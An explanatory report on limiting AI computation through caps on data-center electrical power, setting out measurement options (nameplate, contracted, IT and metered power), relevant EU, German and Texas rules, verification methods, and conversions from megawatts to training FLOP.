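# Limiting AI computing by limiting data-center electrical power

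## How AI data centers use power, and the case for capping it

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. AI data centers hold large numbers of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and inference runs the trained model to produce outputs for users. Both consist of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and every operation uses some electricity.

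A power cap is a binding limit on how much electricity AI data centers can draw at any one time. A government could set one for a site, a company or the whole country, and several governments could agree to hold each other to one. They would do so to slow AI development that they consider dangerous. The main obstacle to any such agreement, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), is that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI industry if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors therefore need something to measure, such as chips, the operations that go into a training run, or megawatts. Megawatts are attractive at first sight because the largest AI sites now need as much electricity as a city.

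### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. Power is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days at a site that draws a steady 100 MW. The run uses 100 MW × 24 hours × 100 days = 240,000 MWh. With ten times as many of the same chips, and work that divides cleanly among them, a 1,000 MW site could finish the job in ten days using the same energy. A yearly energy quota would count both runs the same, whereas a 100 MW power cap would allow only the slower one. A power cap limits how fast a party can compute, and therefore how much computation it can do in a month or a year, but the total keeps growing for as long as the site runs.

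### From the grid to the chip

Most large data centers take their electricity from the public grid. Transmission lines carry it at 100,000 volts or more, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so less energy is lost in the wires. A substation at or near the site, a fenced yard of switches and large transformers, lowers the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Cables then carry the power to each building, where smaller transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

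Backup batteries and diesel generators sit along the same route. If the grid supply fails, the batteries take over almost at once and supply power for a few minutes while the generators start. Inside the computer hall, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Every conversion turns a little of the electricity into heat.

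AI work also puts an unusual load on this equipment. In training, thousands of chips compute in step and then pause together to exchange results, so a whole hall's power draw can jump or fall at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that gathers energy statistics, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that power draw at AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half the rated server load within a second. Batteries smooth out these swings, and the IEA thinks data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

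Some developers generate electricity on site with gas plants because grid connections have become slow to obtain, especially in the United States. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may supply data centers by 2030. To keep the supply reliable, a developer has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center needs.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. By 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, so the cooling equipment has to be large too. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organization Epoch AI, describes how cooling works at modern sites. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb the servers' heat, then passes that heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Much of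 this equipment is visible from above, and Epoch's researchers often use it to estimate a site's power.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the share of a data center's electricity that reaches the AI chips (GPUs) at about 40 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that, at sites of the largest cloud companies, peak facility power is about 1.2 times IT power, meaning the power delivered to servers, storage and networking. On these figures, a facility drawing 100 MW would deliver about 83 MW to its computing equipment, with 40 MW going to the AI chips and 43 MW to processors, memory, networking and other server parts. Cooling and electrical losses would account for the remaining 17 MW. A limit of "100 MW" could refer to the power at any of several of these points, so its drafters would have to specify which.

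### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI estimates the power of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated November 6, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in operation. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

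These figures are estimates of capacity, not metered readings. Epoch expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. Its estimate is less than 10 percent higher than Colossus 2's, so it is far from certain which site has more power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest in the world by computing capacity. If the power and computing estimates are both right, Colossus 2 has more computing capacity per megawatt.

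Much larger sites are under construction. These are the five biggest that Epoch tracks, by the IT power it projects for them when complete:

| Site | Projected IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

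Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, together with the facilities that house them, would need about 30 GW to run at full load. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and about 19 GW in the Netherlands. Epoch AI took the number of AI chips sold by the five largest manufacturers, multiplied it by each chip's maximum rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to cover everything else a facility needs. Actual use is lower because the chips don't all run at full load at the same time.

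The IEA measures energy instead, and covers data centers of every kind, including those that host ordinary websites and business software. Its figure for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh), or an average draw of about 55 GW. That is about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

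Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50 percent more, while global electricity demand grew by 3 percent. Capacity has grown faster than consumption. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced purpose-built AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year. Ostrovsky also reports that data-center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI estimates that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

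Nobody knows how long this growth can continue, and forecasts differ widely. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, whereas five years of annual doubling would multiply their use by 32. The IEA's lower figure reflects physical bottlenecks, including gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and a backlog of applications for grid connections (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Ostrovsky gives a higher estimate, writing that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. A government choosing a cap today would have little idea how far below uncapped power use it would end up.

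### Five premises

The argument for a power cap is that governments could limit AI computation by limiting data centers' electrical power, and could check that other governments were doing the same. This argument depends on five claims.

1. AI computation needs power in a known proportion. A chip's rate of computation cannot exceed the power it receives multiplied by its energy efficiency: R ≤ P × E, where R is in FLOP per second, P is in watts and E is in FLOP per joule (one joule is one watt for one second). Anyone who knows E for the best hardware available can convert a limit on megawatts into a limit on computation, and can revise it as E improves. For the completed Colossus 2, Epoch AI projects computing capacity equal to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, on 1,531 MW of IT power. That is roughly 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt.

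2. Large power supplies are hard to hide. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a substation and transmission lines, or else its own power plant with a supply of fuel. It also has to release a similar amount of heat into its surroundings. Utilities know who their biggest customers are, and satellites can photograph construction. On this premise a state could not put all of that together without other states noticing.

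3. Large power supplies are slow to build. A truck can deliver a rack of chips in a day, but transformers and turbines come from factories with long order books, and a new grid connection takes studies, permits and construction. A government that decided to break the agreement would therefore need a long time to gain much from doing so. Arms-control specialists speak of breakout time, which here means the time from breaking the limit to reaching some defined dangerous capability.

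4. Governments can define and measure the quantity. Electricity has standard units and mature meters, and grid connection agreements commonly state the maximum draw that a customer may take. Confidentiality matters here as well. Baker and colleagues note that, historically, states have needed verification methods that do not leak sensitive information, and AI companies have a great deal of it. A site's total draw gives away very little about the models inside.

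5. A rule can tie the quantity to the AI activity of concern. Data centers also process payments, stream video and forecast the weather, and an AI site may spend one week training a new model and the next serving an old one to customers. A cap needs some way to single out the megawatts that matter, whether by the kind of facility, the kind of chip or the use.

These five claims support each other. Visibility is more useful when construction is slow, because other governments then have time to respond to a violation they see. Exact metering is of little use if power use has no stable relation to computation, or if nobody can tell worrying computation from the rest. So all of them need to hold at least roughly, and if one is weak, the argument depends more on the others.

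### Who has proposed using power, and for what

Most of the writing on AI and electricity treats power as a practical constraint on the industry. The IEA examines whether grids and equipment makers can keep up with demand. Epoch AI's writers have tended to think that developers will find the power they need. Ostrovsky points out that energy costs little compared with the chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for electricity too. Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued similarly in a December 2025 newsletter, which Epoch AI summarizes as a case that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. All of them are forecasting the effect of an obstacle that the industry would like to remove, not recommending a limit.

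Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have mostly treated power use as evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists energy monitoring as one of five "national technical means", alongside remote sensing, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Energy monitoring means looking for patterns of electricity consumption that suggest a large cluster of GPUs. On-site inspections would establish how big a data center is and whether it complies.

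In a working paper for the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one of which uses sensors such as power meters, placed on individual chips or whole server racks, to estimate how much computation a cluster has done. Inspectors would then check whether the operator's declared work adds up to that total. The estimate would have a margin of error, and the method still has unsolved technical problems. The paper cites Heim and colleagues (2024) for the point that power draw may also help distinguish AI development from deployment, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) for the view that sorting workloads this way could be valuable. But Baker and colleagues consider that signal too coarse to complete any part of verification by itself, and they class it, like satellite images, as a supplement.

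They also say that energy policy, combined with export controls, could keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states. However, they would prefer an agreement to count computation rather than electricity. Electricity has so many other uses that they think tracking it would be more intrusive than tracking AI computing.

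## Four ways to count a data center's megawatts

The drafters of a 100 MW power cap would have to choose what to count. They could add up the ratings of the equipment at a site (nameplate capacity), look up how much power the grid connection agreement allows the site to draw (contracted capacity), count only the power that reaches the computers (IT power), or read a meter (metered power). One of these figures can be several times another at the same site, so the choice determines which sites exceed the cap.

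The owner of a hypothetical campus plans four computer halls and has finished two. Each hall has four sets of power and cooling equipment, any three of which can support 30 MW of computers. Servers fill the first hall and half of the second. The grid connection can supply 75 MW now and 150 MW from 2028. The campus has 40 backup diesel generators of 3 MW each, although 25 could run both halls. The owner states a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25, meaning that the whole site uses 1.25 times as much energy as its computing equipment.

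### Nameplate capacity

Nameplate capacity is the sum of the maximum ratings that manufacturers print on the installed equipment, whether or not the equipment ever runs at that level. A rule has to specify which machines to add up, because the same electricity passes through several of them. A total that included transformers, backup power supplies and servers would count each megawatt three times.

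The campus's generators total 120 MW. Its servers total 54 MW, with 36 MW in the full hall and 18 MW in the other. The full hall can hold more than 30 MW of servers because they seldom all draw their maximum power at once.

Manufacturers publish the ratings, and the owner keeps an inventory of what it has bought. An inspector would compare that inventory with invoices and then count the machines. Counting 40 generators in a yard takes about an hour, but counting a hundred thousand chips takes much longer and shows the inspector exactly what hardware the company owns.

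A cap on generator nameplate would penalize reliability, since 15 spare generators would use up 45 MW of this owner's allowance. A cap on server nameplate would give owners a reason to argue for lower ratings. Operators can limit the power of many AI chips in software, and an owner might say that a 1,000-watt chip held to 700 watts should count as 700. An inspector who agreed would have to make sure nobody later raised the limit.

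### Contracted capacity

Contracted capacity is the maximum draw that a grid connection agreement allows. For the campus, this is 75 MW today and 150 MW from 2028. Since the owner may have signed for both phases at once, a cap also needs a rule on whether future phases count. If they do, the campus exceeds a 100 MW cap before the third hall is built.

The utility and the customer each hold a copy of the agreement, so an inspector can compare the two. The inspector can also check whether the transformers at the substation could carry much more power than the agreement allows. Neither check requires entering a computer hall. Where the state owns the utility, the party under inspection may control both copies, which makes the transformer check more important.

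An owner could get around this kind of cap by generating electricity on site. An owner who relied on the grid could no longer reserve power for later growth. Developers may also reserve more power than they end up using. Texas is writing rules for large electricity users under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), the draft would impose substantial financial obligations on these users, partly so that utilities aren't left with transmission lines built for demand that never arrives. Unused reservations also let consumption rise without a new agreement, as in Ireland, where data centers' metered use kept growing under a freeze on new connections.

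### IT power and PUE

IT power is the power delivered to servers, storage and networking equipment, and a figure for it can be either rated or measured. The two finished halls have a rated IT power of 60 MW, which is the most their IT equipment can draw. Last year that equipment drew 44 MW at its peak and 36 MW on average.

To get from IT power to the power of the whole site, engineers use PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the data center ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

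The international standard for PUE is ISO/IEC 30134-2, and EN 50600-4-2 is its European counterpart. Both use energy totals for a full year, so that summer cooling doesn't distort the result. The campus averaged 45 MW in total and 36 MW for IT equipment, so its PUE was 45 ÷ 36 = 1.25. A PUE in a planning document is only a forecast of this ratio.

The standard has three categories, which differ in where the operator measures IT energy: at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS, the battery system that bridges a grid failure), at the distribution units that feed the racks, or at the IT equipment itself. If the campus loses 1 MW in the wiring between the UPS and the servers, a meter at the UPS shows 36 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.25, while meters at the servers show 35 MW and a PUE of 1.29. A July 2026 draft of new EU rules moves the measurement to the racks. Linklaters' *Sustainability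 labelling for European data centres* (2026) says this will probably improve PUE values, but by this arithmetic it would worsen them, because the operator can no longer count wiring losses as IT energy.

PUE determines how much computing equipment fits under a limit on the whole site's power. The draft EU scheme grades data centers from A, for a PUE of 1.15 or less, to G, for more than 1.9. Under a 100 MW site limit, a class A operator could use at least 87 MW for computing and a class G operator less than 53 MW. An operator that lowered its PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 by improving its cooling would gain 11 MW for computing under that limit, but none under a limit on IT power.

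The ratio also depends on how full a site is, since pumps, fans and transformers use some electricity even when most racks are empty. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found an average PUE of 1.43 at colocation sites, which rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and 1.24 at co-hosting sites, where the operator provides the servers. One possible reason, according to the assessment, is that colocation operators can't control how much their customers use, and presumably often have to keep spare capacity for them. The invented campus would probably have a worse PUE now than when full, but the figures here use 1.25 throughout. PUE also doesn't measure useful work. Leaving idle servers on can improve the ratio because it adds to IT energy.

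The owner holds the records of IT power, including the design documents and internal meter readings. To check a reading, inspectors would need sealed meters inside the building, and would have to trace the wiring to be sure that no rack gets power that bypasses them. To check a rating, they would add up what the UPS units, distribution equipment and cooling can support. Some loads are hard to classify as IT or cooling. A fan inside a server counts as IT equipment, but a pump that does a similar job for a liquid-cooled hall counts as cooling. An owner under an IT cap could therefore fit slightly more computing under it by moving cooling out of the servers.

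### Metered power

Metered power is the power a site actually draws, as a meter records it over a stated interval. Most electricity meters record energy and divide it by time. The campus's highest reading last year was 55 MW, when it used 13.75 MWh in a quarter of an hour. Its average for the year was 45 MW.

The utility has readings from its billing meter, and the owner has its own meters further inside the site. An inspector could seal the main meter, read it remotely and compare it with the flow that the utility records on its side of the substation. The inspector would then only need to look for supplies that bypass the meter. The owner benefits from a metered cap because idle equipment and spare capacity don't count toward it, but the readings give other governments a continuous record of when the site is busy.

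The averaging interval affects what such a cap allows. Power draw swings quickly during AI training, so a campus that averages 55 MW over 15 minutes may be jumping between 40 and 70 MW. These swings matter to grid engineers but matter little for a limit on computation, which depends on the total energy used over the period.

Long intervals are more of a problem, because a cap on a yearly average is an energy quota. Under a 100 MW cap, a 300 MW site could run at full power for about four months, use up its yearly allowance, and then shut down until the new year. With an interval of an hour or less, the site could not run far above 100 MW for long.

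Readings also need to be continuous. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* (2025) describes how Texas has based big customers' transmission bills on their power use during four 15-minute periods in the previous year when electricity supply was tight. This gives customers an incentive to cut back at those times. Data centers would do the same if inspectors took only a few readings at predictable times.

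### Grid draw and site use

A meter at the grid connection shows everything a site uses only if the grid is its only supply. In general:

site use = grid draw + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

Batteries can hide a peak from the grid meter, but they can't add energy over a longer period. A site with a 100 MW cap might use 120 MW for 12 hours and 70 MW for the next 12, exceeding the cap for half the day but averaging 95 MW. A battery that supplies 20 MW during the first 12 hours keeps the grid reading at 100 MW, then recharges during the next 12. Over the full day, the grid still supplies all the energy the site uses, plus what the battery loses.

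On-site generation can hide a large part of a site's power use from the grid meter indefinitely. If the campus owner ran a gas plant at a steady 40 MW, the grid meter would show 15 MW at the busiest time, when the halls were using 55 MW. A cap on use therefore needs a meter on every supply, including the backup generators.

The table applies a 100 MW cap to the campus as it is today, to the campus with all four halls full, and to a version of the full campus that runs mostly on gas. The gas version has 150 MW of turbines, including spares, which supply a steady 100 MW. It also has a 50 MW grid connection and no diesel generators. Figures above 100 exceed the cap.

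| What the cap counts (MW) | Today | Full | Full, mostly on gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator nameplate | 120 | 240 | 150 |
| Server nameplate | 54 | 144 | 144 |
| Contracted capacity, current phase | 75 | 150 | 50 |
| Rated IT power | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Metered IT power, yearly average | 36 | 96 | 96 |
| Metered grid draw, highest 15 minutes | 55 | 147 | 47 |
| Metered site use, highest 15 minutes | 55 | 147 | 147 |
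| Metered site use, yearly average | 45 | 120 | 120 |

Today's campus complies on every measure except generator nameplate, although it would also fail on contracted capacity if the 2028 phase counted. The full campus complies only if the cap applies to IT power averaged over a year. Moving the full campus to gas also brings its contracted capacity and grid draw under the cap, while its computers do the same work.

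### How existing laws define the quantity

Laws in the EU, Germany and Texas already define the size of a data center or other large load, and each measures it differently. They impose reporting, efficiency or connection requirements above a size threshold, but none caps total power.

The EU counts megawatts by server nameplate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*, which is in force, requires yearly reports from operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of "installed information technology power demand". It defines this as the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. An operator that can't determine this sum may report the rated IT load instead, but must state which figure it used. The invented campus could therefore report either 54 or 60 MW.

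The regulation's metering rules would suit a power cap fairly well. Operators measure the total energy entering the data center at every supply point, and measure the contribution of backup generators separately. They normally measure IT energy at the UPS, and they keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years. But the Commission and member states keep each site's figures confidential, and the published statistics group all sites above 10 MW together, so a 15 MW data center is in the same class as a gigawatt AI campus.

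In the first reporting round, only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35 percent, reported, according to the Commission's 2025 assessment. The estimate is rough because it draws partly on a voluntary directory, and no member state could supply a full count of the data centers on its territory. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* (2025) says the foundation knew of no consequences for failing to report. A government that signed a power cap would need at least a complete list of its data centers, which the EU did not have after its first year of mandatory reporting.

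The reports that did arrive suggest a wide gap between nameplate power and actual use. The median installed IT power was 1,287 kW. The median IT energy use was about 5.38 GWh a year, equivalent to a steady 614 kW, or a little under half the median installed power. The two medians may come from different sites, and most of these data centers are far smaller than an AI campus, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The averages imply that IT equipment ran at about 10 percent of its installed power, which is hard to believe, and the assessment warns that outliers and possible mix-ups of units distort some of its figures.

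A second EU regulation would turn these reports into public labels. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission put it forward on September 21, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize it before it could enter into force. The first labels are due in 2027. Several provisions in the drafts would be loopholes in a power cap. A March 2026 version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), exempts data centers that exclusively support defense and civil protection, makes reporting voluntary for sites not yet in operation, and leaves auditing of the data to a later review. The Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) also let operators subtract the energy they use to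 raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse. The reported total would then no longer match metered consumption, although the deduction makes sense in a scheme to encourage heat recovery.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 has a lower threshold and measures something closer to contracted capacity. It covers data centers with a "non-redundant rated electrical connection power" of 300 kW or more. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, interprets this in its guide *Leitfaden Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024) as the sum of the maximum power needed for operation, so a duplicate feed wouldn't count. While the Act was still a bill, another industry association, eco, objected that rated connection power does not depend on consumption. That is a fair objection to an energy-saving law, but it would be an advantage in a limit on how much power a data center could use.

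A draft amendment from April 2026 would switch Germany to the EU's measure and threshold, 500 kW of installed IT demand. The data-center association GDA (2026) welcomes the change. The Act also limits PUE to 1.2 for new data centers from July 2026, according to MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power*. A new hall that is still half empty will struggle to meet that limit. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) supports the draft's proposal to take IT utilization into account.

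Texas counts demand at the grid connection, and its threshold is 150 times the EU's. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to write standards for new or expanded connections where total demand at one site exceeds 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Greenberg Traurig gives the threshold as 75 MW or more. The invented campus, with a first phase of exactly 75 MW, would be covered only under Greenberg Traurig's version, and its owner could avoid the standards under either version by requesting 74 MW.

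The Public Utility Commission of Texas voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft of these connection standards. It has also adopted a separate rule, *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*, for large customers located next to an existing power plant. A plant that used to supply the grid may supply the customer instead, so the customer's net draw from the grid can look small while the grid loses the plant's output.

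### Three hard cases

Suppose the owner of a finished data center with a live 150 MW connection leaves it empty. Its server nameplate is zero, and its meter shows perhaps 1 MW for lighting and ventilation. The EU's measure of installed IT demand would also be zero, so the owner would have nothing to report. But the slow part of the work is done, and the owner only has to add servers. A cap on contracted capacity or on rated IT power would count the building in full. If negotiators wanted to exempt empty buildings, they could require the utility to disconnect the main transformers, which inspectors could easily check.

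Suppose the full campus has two legal owners, each with two halls and a 75 MW agreement. Each owner complies with a 100 MW site cap, even though the campus is physically unchanged. The EU regulation requires each operator on a shared campus to report separately, which is reasonable for statistics but would make this kind of split easy. The Texas phrase "single site" is more useful, but someone still has to define a site. A cap could treat buildings as one site if they share a substation, a fence or a high-speed data link, regardless of who owns them.

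Tenants complicate ownership further. More than half of the data centers in the first EU reporting round were colocation sites, where one company runs the building and others own the servers. The building's operator can read the main meter but may not know what equipment the tenants have installed. German law partly addresses this by separately defining an operator of IT equipment in someone else's data center, starting at 50 kW. Texas had not settled the question as of October 2025. Slides for the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *NASEO Powering Up Data Centers and NASEO-NARUC GEB Working Group Webinar* (2025) list owner or operator versus tenant as an issue for its rules to address. A power cap would be simplest if it held the building's operator responsible for the site total and each server owner for its own total across all sites.

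Chips that are installed but switched off are the most worrying case for a cap on metered power. An owner could fill all four halls, run two of them, truthfully report using less than 100 MW, and then turn on the rest within hours. Server nameplate power would include the idle chips, and rated IT power would include the halls that house them. If the agreement limits only power use, inspectors could ask the owner to remove the idle chips, or to disconnect their racks and let inspectors seal the breakers. Inspectors could tell from a broken seal that someone had restored power, though the seal wouldn't prevent it.

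### Limits on potential and limits on use

Rated IT power is the best of the four measures for limiting potential, meaning the most computing power that a site could run. It counts the empty building and the idle chips, owners can't get around it by generating power on site, and it leaves out the spare generators that inflate nameplate totals. But the cap should also count the computers that a site could run by using its spare power and cooling equipment. The EU regulation defines rated load as what a site can support with "the desired service availability", and the German definition leaves out redundancy. An owner who had decided to break an agreement might accept a few more failures and use the spare equipment. With all four sets of power and cooling equipment in use in each hall, the invented campus could run 80 MW of computers in its two finished halls instead of 60 MW, so its rated IT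 power should be counted as 80 MW.

Inspectors would need access to the halls to check that figure, so they would also want one they could get from outside. Contracted capacity plus on-site generating capacity is an upper limit on the power a site can sustain. For today's campus, this total is 195 MW if the diesel generators are included, far more than the halls could use. That makes it a poor quantity to cap but a useful check, because an increase would be a sign of expansion before any new hall was ready.

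A limit on use should use metered power, with a meter on every supply and measurement intervals of an hour or less. If a site also hosts ordinary computing, its AI halls would need separate meters. A use limit would be easier to negotiate because owners could keep the equipment they have already paid for, but they could also use that equipment to break the agreement. If the full campus kept its metered use to 100 MW, its owner could return to 147 MW in the time it takes to restart the servers.

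## How much computation a megawatt buys, and how fast that changes

A power cap limits computation only indirectly, so governments that set one need a rate for converting megawatts into operations. That rate depends on the chips, the number format they use and how busy the operator keeps them. It also rises every year, so a cap fixed in megawatts allows more computation over time.

### The conversion

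The total computation a site can do over a given period is:

C = (P ÷ PUE) × s × E × U × t

C is in FLOP, P is the power of the whole facility in watts, and t is the duration in seconds. Dividing P by PUE gives the IT power, and s is the share of IT power that goes to AI servers. E is the peak number of operations per second that those servers can do per watt they draw. U is utilization, the share of that peak that the servers reach in real work. It is always below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and because training runs stop when hardware fails.

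Suppose a 100 MW site trains a model on H100 chips for 90 days. With a PUE of 1.2, about 83 MW reaches the IT equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but the processors, storage and network switches that support it also draw power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the chip's rating by 2.03 to cover these, which gives 1.42 kW per H100. Because that figure includes the network and storage, s is 1 if the site runs only AI. The site can power about 58,600 chips.

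Each H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes E about 7.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second per watt. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent utilization when they estimate how large a system a training run needs. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

C = (100,000,000 ÷ 1.2) × 1 × (7.0 × 10¹¹) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100 MW site could do that much in about 250 days, so a cap at this level would have slowed a training run of that size on H100s but not prevented it.

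PUE shifts the result modestly. At 1.1, which Pilz and colleagues estimate as the 2025 average for AI data centers, the total is 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for peak operation, it is 1.5 × 10²⁶. The higher PUE is more relevant to a cap on a site's highest draw, because the site must leave enough power for cooling on the hottest day. Utilization matters more. Raising it from 40 to 50 percent would give an operator a quarter more computation from the same megawatts, and a power meter could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

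### A 2026 system, and smaller numbers

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA rates the rack at 227 kW at full power, or 3.15 kW per GPU including its share of the other parts. NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each GPU, about four times the H100's rate. The rack rating leaves out the network between racks. For NVIDIA's previous generation, Epoch AI estimates that all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, so s, the servers' share of IT power, is 1 ÷ 1.14, or 0.88.

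The 100 MW site then has 73 MW for racks, enough for 322 racks holding about 23,200 GPUs. At the same 40 percent utilization, it does 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is only 60 percent more than the H100 site does, because each Rubin GPU does far more computation but also needs more than twice the power.

The gain is much larger if the developer uses a shorter number format. A 16-bit number takes up 16 binary digits, and an 8-bit number takes up half as many. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller and there is less data to move. Developers have found that many steps in training and inference still work despite the rounding. The table shows how much computation 100 MW can support over 90 days in each format, at 40 percent utilization.

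| System | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | not supported |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The figures on the right are optimistic. Memory and networks don't speed up as much as arithmetic, so utilization will probably fall, and developers keep some sensitive steps in longer formats. Still, an agreement that limited FLOP without specifying a number format could cause a lot of confusion. Epoch AI's records of training runs count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and by that count the same Rubin racks could perform almost nine times as many operations after switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

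NVIDIA's own specification for a 100 MW site implies still more computation. It lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would come to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. But at full power, the GPU racks alone would need 126 MW. The specification depends on software that holds most of the chips below full power, and NVIDIA acknowledges that training leaves less room for this than inference does. For a training run, 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP is better treated as an upper bound.

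Existing sites differ about as much as these examples do. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus has the computing power of 700,000 H100s on about 1.1 GW, or roughly 640 H100s per megawatt. It projects about 1,200 per megawatt for Colossus 2. An inspector who knew only the two sites' megawatts and applied one conversion rate to both could be wrong about a site's computing power by a factor of almost two.

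### How fast hardware efficiency improves

Pilz and colleagues give the best estimate of how fast the efficiency of whole AI systems improves. They studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, between 2019 and 2025, and divided each system's theoretical peak 16-bit performance by the peak power of its data center. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43.

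Most of the power figures behind that estimate are calculated from the number and type of chips, because owners had published the power of only about 15 percent of the systems in the full dataset. The researchers used the same 2.03 multiplier for every chip, so their method can't detect improvements in the other parts of a server. They also estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. However, their calculated power agreed closely with the reported figure at the sites where they had both.

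Nearly all the improvement came from new chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of AI data centers fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which alone would have raised efficiency by less than 2 percent a year. Efficiency rose in jumps as the leading sites moved from one chip generation to the next.

Estimates for chips alone are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) is based on the most efficient processors available at each date. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every three years, or rose about 26 percent a year. So the plausible range for hardware is about 25 to 43 percent a year, and most of the difference comes from which chips the researchers included.

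All of these rates use manufacturers' peak figures, and real workloads don't always match them. The most useful check is *Where Do the Joules Go?* (January 2026), which measured the energy that language models used on the H100 and its successor, the B200, at the same response speed. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35 percent, or about 1.5 times as much output per joule. Results ranged from 82 percent less energy to 53 percent more. In one case where the B200 used more, a large model needed a third less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s, where the operator could process fewer requests at once.

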